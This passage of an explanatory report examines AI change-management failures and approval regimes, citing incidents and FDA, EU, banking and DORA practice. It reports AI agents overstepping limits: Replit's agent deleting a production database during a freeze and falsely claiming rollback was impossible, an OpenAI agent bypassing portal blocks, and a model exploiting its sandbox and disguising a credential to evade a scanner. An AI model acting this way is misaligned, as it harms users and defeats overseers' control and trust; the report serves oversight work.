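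According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the fault, and it was over within a few hours. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised to stop employees from editing the instructions without review and to have a team monitor the replies around the clock. It did not explain how someone had got past the review.

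xAI had a warning three months earlier, in February, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a single employee and said the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He took this as a sign that the system was working, because users could read the instructions. But xAI had relied on outsiders to catch an edit that it might have caught itself.

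The July fault was more serious. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before Grok receives a post and accidentally added old instructions. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI said it normally tests the complete chatbot before releasing a change, but did not make clear whether it had tested this update that way.

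*Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (Engadget, 2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours before it disabled the chatbot. The update went live at 11 p.m., so xAI switched Grok off at 3 p.m. the next day, at least three hours after noticing the fault. xAI removed the old code, restructured the software around it and published the new instructions.

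The old code may not be the whole explanation. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* found that on 6 July, a day before the faulty update, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. xAI removed this line on the night of 8 July, according to GitHub's logs, but did not include it among the lines it blamed in its statement. Both sets of instructions may have contributed, and outsiders cannot separate their effects.

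Publishing the instructions did make some outside checking possible. The Decoder describes how New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions that xAI had used at different times and compared the answers. But according to xAI, the lines that caused the July fault were added to the instructions later, in code that the public could not see. The published file showed what the company meant to tell the model, but only a trace of the complete text sent to the model would have shown the added lines.

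### Faults in serving Claude, August and September 2025

A model's answers can get worse even when nobody has changed the model or its instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models.

A routing error lasted the longest. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up requests tended to return to the same server.

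Separately, a faulty configuration deployed on 25 August occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The remaining fault appeared after 26 August 2025, when Anthropic's engineers replaced a patch from December 2024 with what they believed was a proper fix. The patch was for an error that sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. Unknown to the engineers, it had also been hiding a deeper error in the software that selects tokens, which took effect once the patch was gone.

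Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks before deploying changes, and released the changes to small groups first. These checks missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like ordinary variation, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic says it had no clear way to link user reports to its recent changes, and making such links is one of the main uses of a change record.

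Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could look at the conversations in which the faults occurred. The rules protect users, but operators that follow them will sometimes take longer to find a fault.

Anthropic reversed the faulty configuration on 2 September. It withdrew the token-selection change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after more user reports. The routing fix went out on 4 September but did not reach all of Anthropic's own service until 16 September, six weeks after the error began. Anthropic marked the incident resolved on 17 September in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), but the postmortem dates the fix on Amazon's cloud service to 18 September. Anthropic then developed tests that better distinguish a working set-up from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on live servers.

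A dated model name would not have protected customers from these faults, because the model itself had not changed.

### Changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The following spring, Claude Code users complained that the product had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | Purpose | Dates | Problem |
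|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the answers less intelligent |
| Delete old reasoning when a user resumes a session that has been idle for over an hour | Make resuming cheaper and faster | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted the reasoning again on every later turn |
| Add an instruction to keep messages short | Make a new model less wordy | 16 to 20 April | The score on one coding evaluation fell by 3% |

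Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. Based on its tests, it expected slightly less intelligence and much less waiting, and a message in the product explained the new default. The company misjudged how customers would value this tradeoff. It made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the earlier default after customers said they would rather have the more intelligent setting and turn it down for simple tasks.

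The deletion bug removed the agent's old reasoning, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Shah and Kathrotia want the surrounding software to log this kind of silent loss from the context. The bug got past human and automated code reviewers, several kinds of automated test, and employees who used the product. Two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

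Anthropic tested the brevity instruction internally for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no regression. Staff found the drop only during the investigation, when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed it.

Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March. Because the changes affected different users on different dates, the complaints looked like scattered dissatisfaction. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for degrading the product "silently" for seven weeks before explaining why. The word "silently" is unfair for the change in reasoning effort, which Anthropic announced in the product, but the explanation did come about seven weeks after the first change.

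Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it edits Claude Code's instructions, to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence, and to have more employees use the same version as the public. It had already promised more sensitive tests in September 2025, but the faults then were in its servers, and better server tests would not necessarily catch a bad default in a product.

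### The Replit agent that deleted a database, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application with a database of business executives. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the application's live production database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent doing development work had been able to delete production data. The model had been instructed to observe a freeze, but apparently nothing outside the model enforced it.

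Lemkin noticed the deletion himself and posted about it on 18 July. The agent had told him that Replit could not roll back a database and that it had destroyed every version. According to later posts reproduced by LatestLY, the rollback did work. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Its statement about the backups was false, so there is little reason to trust its account of its own motives. Users who need to know whether data can be restored should try restoring it before an emergency.

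Two days after Lemkin's posts, Masad said Replit had started automatically separating development databases from production ones. Replit was also working on a mode in which users can plan changes without the agent touching their code. In a post quoted by The Stack, he described the existing backups as a "one-click restore". He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Most of the public account comes from the two men's posts.

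Replit could recover the data, so an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that the case was not a catastrophic software failure. That is true of the outcome, but the permissions had failed to prevent the damage, and the backups only limited it afterwards.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal, June 2026

In an internal evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent lacked some of the safeguards found in public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. It then got around repeated blocks on another body's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files.

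The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and a briefing for the responsible minister said the same. The portal's restrictions were the only known barrier to the agent. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the breach when it happened.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament supply most of the dates, given here in Australian time:

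| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

Sources differ on when OpenAI found the breach. According to the company's own account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI reviewed past activity after another incident in July and found the breach in mid-August. The tabled documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so it may have known earlier.

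The widely reported figure of 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, runs from the American date of the access, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Services Australia needed to know only which portal was vulnerable before it could close it, although a premature warning can mislead its recipient. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company also sent its email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

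On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models that included six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them, possibly because the framework puts cases that affect third parties on a slower track. The government set up a taskforce, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect the agent.

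In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Even leading laboratories have therefore relied on isolation they assumed but had not adequately checked.

### Comparing the cases

In each case, at least one of the four questions about a changing system had no good answer in time: what it can reach, how it behaves, what it has done, and who made the decisions.

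| Case | Unanswered question | Control that would plausibly have helped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | How it behaves | A sycophancy test whose result could block the launch | About 5 days |
| Grok, May | Who decided | Software that rejects an edit without a recorded approval | A few hours |
| Grok, July | How it behaves | Shadow mode, with a check of the complete text sent to the model | 16 hours |
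| Claude servers | How it behaves, and which change was responsible | Continuous tests on live servers, and a change record that covers routing | Up to 6 weeks |
| Claude Code | How it behaves | A separate staged release for each change | 4 to 34 days |
| Replit | What it can reach | No write access to production data during development | Data restored after the deletion |
| Medicare portal | What it can reach, and what it has done | A limit on the agent's web requests, and an earlier review of its traces | 88 days until the portal closed |

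How long these faults lasted depended heavily on how easy they were to see. One antisemitic reply is enough to show that a chatbot has gone wrong, but a forgetful coding agent is hard to tell apart from one making ordinary mistakes, so nobody can be sure until many complaints accumulate. Anthropic reverted the brevity instruction immediately after identifying it as a cause. For subtle faults like these, noticing sooner would help the operator more than rolling back faster.

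Changes that are harmless separately can also do damage when combined. OpenAI had tested the parts of its GPT-4o update individually, and Anthropic says its brevity instruction hurt quality in combination with other edits.

Users supplied the decisive evidence in nearly all of the faulty changes. OpenAI's weekend monitoring included user feedback, and Anthropic says specific, reproducible complaints helped it find the faults. Continuous evaluation therefore benefits from an easy way for customers to report bad answers. Such reports would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the agent was working inside OpenAI and the people affected did not know it had been there.

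### Allowing for hindsight

Picking the right control is easy once the fault is known. A fairer test is whether the organisation had reason to use the control beforehand, and whether its warning would have stood out from false alarms.

The Replit case passes this test most clearly. By 2025, least privilege had been a published principle for fifty years, and an agent building an application seldom needs to delete the live database. Masad said that such a deletion should never have been possible. Enforced approval of changes to Grok's instructions also passes, because the February episode had already shown that one employee could make an edit the company would disown.

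OpenAI could also have foreseen the need for a sycophancy test. It had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. It is much harder to judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the launch on its testers' unease alone. Testers may often feel that a new version is slightly off, and OpenAI does not report how often they felt this about updates that turned out well.

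Anthropic tried some of its proposed controls for Claude Code on the old faults. It gave its review tool the faulty code changes and the related code needed for context. The tool found the deletion bug when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, but not on the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug did, although Anthropic was already preparing for it internally. The engineers also knew which changes to test. They do not report how many harmless changes the tool would have flagged, so readers cannot tell whether its warning would have received any attention.

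The 3% drop measured with the brevity instruction could have been due to chance. Scores on the same evaluation fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely, but Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how much the scores normally vary.

A change record would have helped less with the server faults than the table suggests. It would have listed the routing adjustment of 29 August, perhaps alongside many other changes from that day that looked just as ordinary. Engineers would still have had to test the suspected changes, but the record would have shortened the search because they could have started with those made just before complaints rose sharply.

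The July Grok fault would probably have appeared in shadow mode. The replies were bad enough for xAI to notice within hours, and copied traffic from X would have contained the kind of posts that triggered them. A few polite test questions might have missed the problem, because the old instructions made Grok reflect the tone of other people's posts.

Medicare is the hardest case. A list of approved websites would probably not have stopped the agent, because a portal of Medicare statistics is an obvious place to research medical spending. Someone would have had to think in advance of a limit that distinguished ordinary requests to that site from attempts to get around its blocks. Reviewing the traces earlier is more realistic, since OpenAI eventually found the incident by searching its records. But that search covered billions of runs, so even a filter that flagged one in a million would have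 left thousands for people to examine. Warning the agency promptly did not require anyone to predict what the agent would do.

### The limits of case reports

Every faulty change described here passed whatever checks its owner applied, or bypassed them. This doesn't show that the checks rarely work, because changes that fail their tests never reach users and so can't appear among these cases. The cases also make users look better at detecting faults than they are, because they leave out the faults that internal tests caught. Faults that nobody noticed are missing too.

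Publicity also affects the selection of cases. Lemkin described his lost database in public posts that reporters followed. Another customer might have restored the data, complained to Replit and left no public record.

The companies also decide how much to explain. xAI did not reveal how someone bypassed its review in May, and it did not reply when PolitiFact asked in July what it was doing about hate speech. Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot check this. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the dates in these reports than the explanations of cause, because users could often compare the dates with their own experience.

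The Medicare case is unusual because the affected organisation kept its own records. Services Australia was still examining its logs on 18 September to confirm that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. The documents show that agency staff graded the impact as "low", while the prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both views are defensible, since the agent apparently reached no patient data but was inside a government system without anyone noticing.

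None of the reports establishes that the new controls work. xAI announced its safeguards in May 2025 and had a worse incident in July. The two incidents had different causes, so the safeguards were insufficient but may still have helped. A long period without incidents would also be weak evidence unless the company disclosed how many changes it had made in that time.

The reports contain almost no data for calculating a failure rate. OpenAI provides the most, reporting five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. If the sycophantic update was one of the five and the other four were sound, one in five failed. With so few updates, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, by a standard calculation that treats them as a random sample. Readers would need a full list of changes, including those stopped before launch and those later reversed, to judge whether one release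 process is safer than another. None of the companies in these cases publishes such a list.

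## Who approves a change, and what regulated industries have learned

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers had doubts about it. An approval procedure sets out before a launch who can refuse a change and what evidence they need to see. Medical device makers, banks and software companies have tried several such procedures, with mixed results.

### One decision, step by step

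The procedure begins with a written proposal that lists every part of the system that would change. Whoever proposes the change assigns it a risk class, which determines how much testing it needs and who must agree. After the tests, the accountable owner approves the change, refuses it or asks for more evidence. The owner then records the reasons, the conditions for restoring the old version, and a date to review the decision.

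The risk class should reflect how much harm the changed system could do and whether anyone could undo it. The size of the edit is a poor guide, since adding email to the refund agent takes one line in its grant. Change record 31, under which M. Ortiz approved version 2 on 9 March, might read like this in full:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Replace the model; add a tool that emails the address on the order |
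| Risk class | High, because nobody can recall an email and the agent reads a year of orders |
| Test results | 1,000 past tickets: 900 correct with each version, 40 newly wrong. 300 planted attempts to extract customer data: none succeeded |
| Accountable owner | M. Ortiz |
| Reasons | Most new failures are small refunds on vague complaints; customers will get answers sooner |
| Conditions of release | 10% of conversations for eight days; a person approves the first 300 emails |
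| Conditions for rollback | Any email that contains another customer's details, or a score of 20 on the sequential test for wrong refunds. The duty manager may act without Ortiz |
| Date of review | 17 March, when the trial ends; again on 9 June, or earlier if the supplier changes the model |

A complete record can still document a poor decision. This decision combines two changes, so if complaints rise, nobody will know whether the model or the email tool caused them, and a rollback will remove both. The 300 failed attacks also don't rule out an occasional leak. A more cautious owner might have approved the new model and held back the email tool for a separate trial. But a later reader can use the record to see what Ortiz knew and disagree with the conclusion.

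The shop should also keep the proposals that Ortiz refuses. Otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether the approval was ever in doubt.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Going through all these steps for every edit to the agent's wording would take more work than most of the edits are worth. Medical device makers have a way around this problem. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. But it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing future changes, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again if each one passes the tests in the plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*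 (2025).

According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper for surgeons, a plan has three parts: a description of the permitted modifications, a protocol with pass marks for each modification, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

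*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs without surgery. The updated version had to reach the same preset targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). The developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets. They also had to show that, for subgroups of patients, the new version was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin.

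The fixed targets and the comparison with the old version catch different problems. Suppose the target for sensitivity is 70% and the old version reaches 80%. A new version at 72% would meet the target but miss patients the old one would have found, which the comparison would catch. But if the comparison allows a loss of 2 points each time, six updates in a row could lower sensitivity to 68%, and only the fixed target would block the sixth.

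Few machine learning-enabled medical devices have plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. These authorisations came before the current guidance, so the share may have grown. The figure also doesn't show how many updates were made under the plans.

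There is little evidence on whether devices with plans later perform better or face fewer recalls, and this group is too small to tell. If one device in 20 had a recall within two years, the 28 devices with plans would have one or two recalls and the 140 without would have about seven. Even if plans halved the risk, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. Manufacturers that write plans may also be more careful in other ways.

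The idea suits part of the refund agent's upkeep. Ortiz could approve, once, a plan that allows wording edits and moves to a newer release of the same model. Any member of the support team could make and record such a change, provided it passed the fixed set of tickets, with no new failures on broken goods, and then went through a staged release. New tools, wider permissions and a higher refund limit would fall outside the plan and need Ortiz's approval each time, however small the edit.

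This approach carries over less well to agents with broader jobs. Fibresolve gives one kind of answer, which its developers can check against a known diagnosis, while an agent that plans its own work can go wrong in ways that no protocol lists. A device maker also controls its model, whereas the shop rents one from a supplier that can change it without running the shop's tests.

### Foreseen and substantial changes under the EU AI Act

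The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. The provider can make a change without a new assessment if the original assessment covered it. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43 requires the provider to have described the planned changes in the technical documentation at the time of the original assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with the same customer.

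The two regimes differ in who checks the list. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before it takes effect. Under the AI Act, the providers of most of the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring software, carry out the assessment themselves, so they both write the list of foreseen changes and judge whether it is acceptable. A provider could be tempted to list a great many changes as foreseen. This risk is smaller for products that already need an outside assessment, such as medical devices.

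The duty can also move from one company to another. Under Article 25, a business that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's obligations. This might happen to an employer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants and rebuilds its ranking method.

After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. This matters when a system changes because the provider may be unable to detect a decline in performance without data from customers. Providers must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them.

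These duties start on the same dates as the logging duty, in December 2027 and August 2028, so nobody yet knows how well they will work. Systems already on the market by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. This exemption gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes to old systems, even ones that would make them safer.

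### Independent challenge in banks

Banks have long used statistical models to set prices and predict which borrowers will default, and US regulators issued guidance on the risks in 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The revised guidance keeps "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can judge a model objectively. They need the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be candid, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. OpenAI's testers in April 2025 had the expertise but apparently not the standing. At a small business, the challenger could be a manager from another department who didn't ask for the email tool, and Ortiz would have to answer that manager in writing.

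A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, the guidance recommends limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Afterwards, the bank compares the model's predictions with real outcomes and considers adjusting the model if they diverge. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, although the vendor may keep the code and data secret. The amount of work depends on how important the model is to the business. The bank should specify who is responsible at each stage.

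Banks that ignore the guidance will face no supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirmed this exclusion in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use such systems.

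By October, the three US banking regulators were asking individual banks about their AI agents, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The sources said the regulators wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, how they approve and track agents' actions, and how they would shut an agent down.

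On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of what the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that validating a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or a supplier's changes alter its behaviour. The framework also covers permissions, human approval and the ability to reverse harmful actions. It calls for records good enough to reconstruct significant actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

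The OCC's risk classes would be useful outside banking. They depend on an action's consequences, whether it is reversible, how independently the system acts, what permissions it has and how sensitive its data are. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats the OCC's point that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, version 2 of the refund agent belongs in a higher class than version 1 because it can send email, however good its new model is.

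The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It is also too recent to know whether it helps examiners find problems they would otherwise have missed. Independent challenge should carry over to agents, since it depends on people and their authority. Comparing predictions with outcomes is harder to carry over, because the shop may never learn that a refund was wrong, whereas a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid.

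### Managers who answer personally

Finance also has the most developed rules on naming a responsible person. The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis damaged confidence in regulators, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop a breach. The manager therefore answers for how well they supervised the work and is not automatically at fault when something goes wrong.

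It is unclear what counts as reasonable steps for a system that changes every month. Members of parliament asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of 2026 what level of assurance it expects from senior managers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, offers examples of good and poor practice but no new rules. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

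The FCA's examples show where some firms fall short. Some had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, or deployed tools before deciding who was in charge, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. The FCA does not say how many firms had these problems, so the examples show only that such gaps exist in a sector that has had named senior managers for ten years.

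Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Firms must register their accountable executives, including one responsible for information technology. These executives must take reasonable steps to prevent certain serious failures. Firms must defer part of the executives' variable pay and reduce it if they fail in their duties.

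If the people named as responsible expect punishment for every failure, they may hide problems or demand so much paperwork that useful fixes are delayed. Kripa Krishnan, who directed disaster-recovery tests at Google, argued that when an exercise goes wrong, staff should focus on fixing the error instead of reprimanding someone. The "reasonable steps" standard allows people to be held accountable without being punished for every failure. Ortiz might have to explain why the email tool went live after 300 tests, but would not necessarily face a penalty because the 301st ticket got through.

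### Do approval boards prevent failures?

Many companies send important software changes for approval to a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote them. The best-known evidence against this practice is *State of DevOps 2019*, a report from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group for software delivery. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

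DORA's explanation is that slow approvals lead teams to release changes in large batches, which are more likely to fail. Its data fitted this explanation. DORA recommends review by a colleague on the same team, backed by automated tests and limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount. A colleague's review also satisfies the common rule that nobody may approve their own work.

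The survey can't show that boards cause poor performance. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, which alone would make boards more common where software fails. Its performance groups also reflect how fast a team delivers, so any process that takes time tends to put a team in a lower group. According to one sentence in the report, earlier research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would count in favour of such approval, but the surrounding text suggests this is a mistake. Google Cloud sells tools for the automated approach that DORA recommends.

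The FCA's *Implementing technology change* examines records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all the changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 major ones. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none that year.

The high approval rate doesn't by itself show that boards review poorly. If 3.8% of major changes cause incidents, a board that predicted every incident would still approve about 96% of changes. Major changes are also more complex, so their higher incident rate doesn't show that review made them worse. Firms whose boards rejected nothing are harder to defend. The average firm in the sample made roughly 2,300 major changes, of which about 90 would cause an incident at the average rate. A board that approved every change was not catching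 many of these, unless it sent weak proposals back for more work without recording a rejection.

Other findings from the FCA support DORA's explanation. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, as did firms whose arrangements for governing change had been in place for more than a year. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, which draws on the consultancy's own research, found no link between sending every change to a board and failure rates or availability. It did find that effective change management in general went with much better availability. These are all correlations, and well-run firms probably do many things right at once. Together, the findings count against sending every change to a committee, but they give no reason to abandon control over changes.

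DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, and it still gives change advisory boards a role in coordinating teams and deciding difficult business trade-offs.

### When outside review is worth the delay

DORA's approach works best when a team can notice a fault quickly and undo it. Neither is possible for a leaked customer record or a harmful diagnosis, so the check has to come before the change. A rough calculation shows when it pays. If *p* is the chance that a change is harmful, *q* the share of harmful changes that a reviewer would catch, *L* the loss from a harmful change and *C* the cost of review, including delay, then review is worthwhile when

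*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

If *p* is the FCA's 3.8% and a reviewer catches one harmful change in five (*q*), a 500-dollar review is worth paying for only when the loss would exceed about 66,000 dollars. The shop's staged release limited the likely cost of extra wrong refunds to about 2,000 dollars, so a new instruction on refunds doesn't justify an outside reviewer, but a tool that could send out a year's orders might. The values of *p* and *q* are guesses for the shop, but the loss varies so much between changes that better estimates usually won't alter their ranking.

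The formula also shows how review can do harm. If waiting for approval leads the team to bundle its changes, *p* rises, and the reviewer has to catch the extra faults before the review does any net good. An outside reviewer should therefore see only a few changes, and each should be small.

AI systems differ from ordinary software in ways that weaken DORA's preferred controls. Automated monitoring quickly detects a crash, but Anthropic needed weeks to trace some of the faults in Claude's answers. Peer review may also be less dependable than in 2019, since the company that He and colleagues studied did less of it as AI wrote more of the code.

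Neither boards nor colleagues can solve the problem of changes made by suppliers. Most firms in the FCA's sample did not track these changes, and told the regulator that suppliers often failed to announce them. Third parties caused 18% of all incidents reported to the FCA in 2019, and 22% of those came from a change, so suppliers' changes caused about 4% of all reported incidents. That share could be higher for a business whose main system runs on a rented model. The firms suggested requiring notice in contracts, although a shop has little bargaining power with a large AI developer.

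### How the laboratories decide

The largest AI developers make the same kind of decision about far more capable systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company paused and then restored internal access to a model that could work alone for very long periods.

Staff had told the model to post the results of a test only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the test's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

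During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user has looked at it. To decide whether these changes were enough, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

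OpenAI followed much of the procedure described above, with a limited release, tests built from past failures and a willingness to stop. But it doesn't report the number of replays or misses, and it acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, so some of the improvement could be luck. It also graded the severity of the misses itself, and one it called "low-severity" was an attempt to get into other employees' computing environments without a good reason. In its post, OpenAI doesn't identify who made the decision or set a threshold for another pause, though it may have recorded both internally.

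OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in the same month. The post does not cover that breach, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the restored model was involved.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An approval procedure should sometimes have this outcome, and the case shows that a bad test result can block a commercial launch. Outsiders can't judge from the Journal's report how bad the result was, or whether a slightly better one would have been enough for release.

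Anthropic has published more of its rules in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. Under version 2, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether those safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders at least knew who was accountable. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, but under version 3 it no longer commits to pausing if it does not have a significant lead over its competitors.

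A serious argument for that change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models may come from developers who take fewer precautions. But a stopping rule is most useful when stopping would mean losing ground to competitors, and the new condition removes the commitment in that situation. Judging the size of a lead also requires information about rivals that the public, and probably Anthropic, can't fully see.

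A device maker cannot loosen its change plan without going back to the FDA, whereas an AI lab can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did. Labs could reduce this difference without waiting for a regulator by publishing the pass mark before a test, and afterwards the result and the name of whoever made the decision. Outsiders could then see whether a release had met its standard, though they would still have to trust the measurements.

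## How the practices can be audited, and what past audits found

Outsiders do not have to trust a company's own measurements if an independent auditor can check them. The procedures below would work for the shop's refund agent, and a larger organisation would apply the same checks to more systems.

### Checking each practice

To audit permissions, the auditor lists the credentials the agent holds, those it used over the past few months, and those its tasks need. The services that issued the credentials are the best source for what the agent holds, because the shop's own inventory may omit a key that a developer copied during the pilot. Traces show what the agent used, and a sample of tickets shows what the work required. The mismatches point to different problems:

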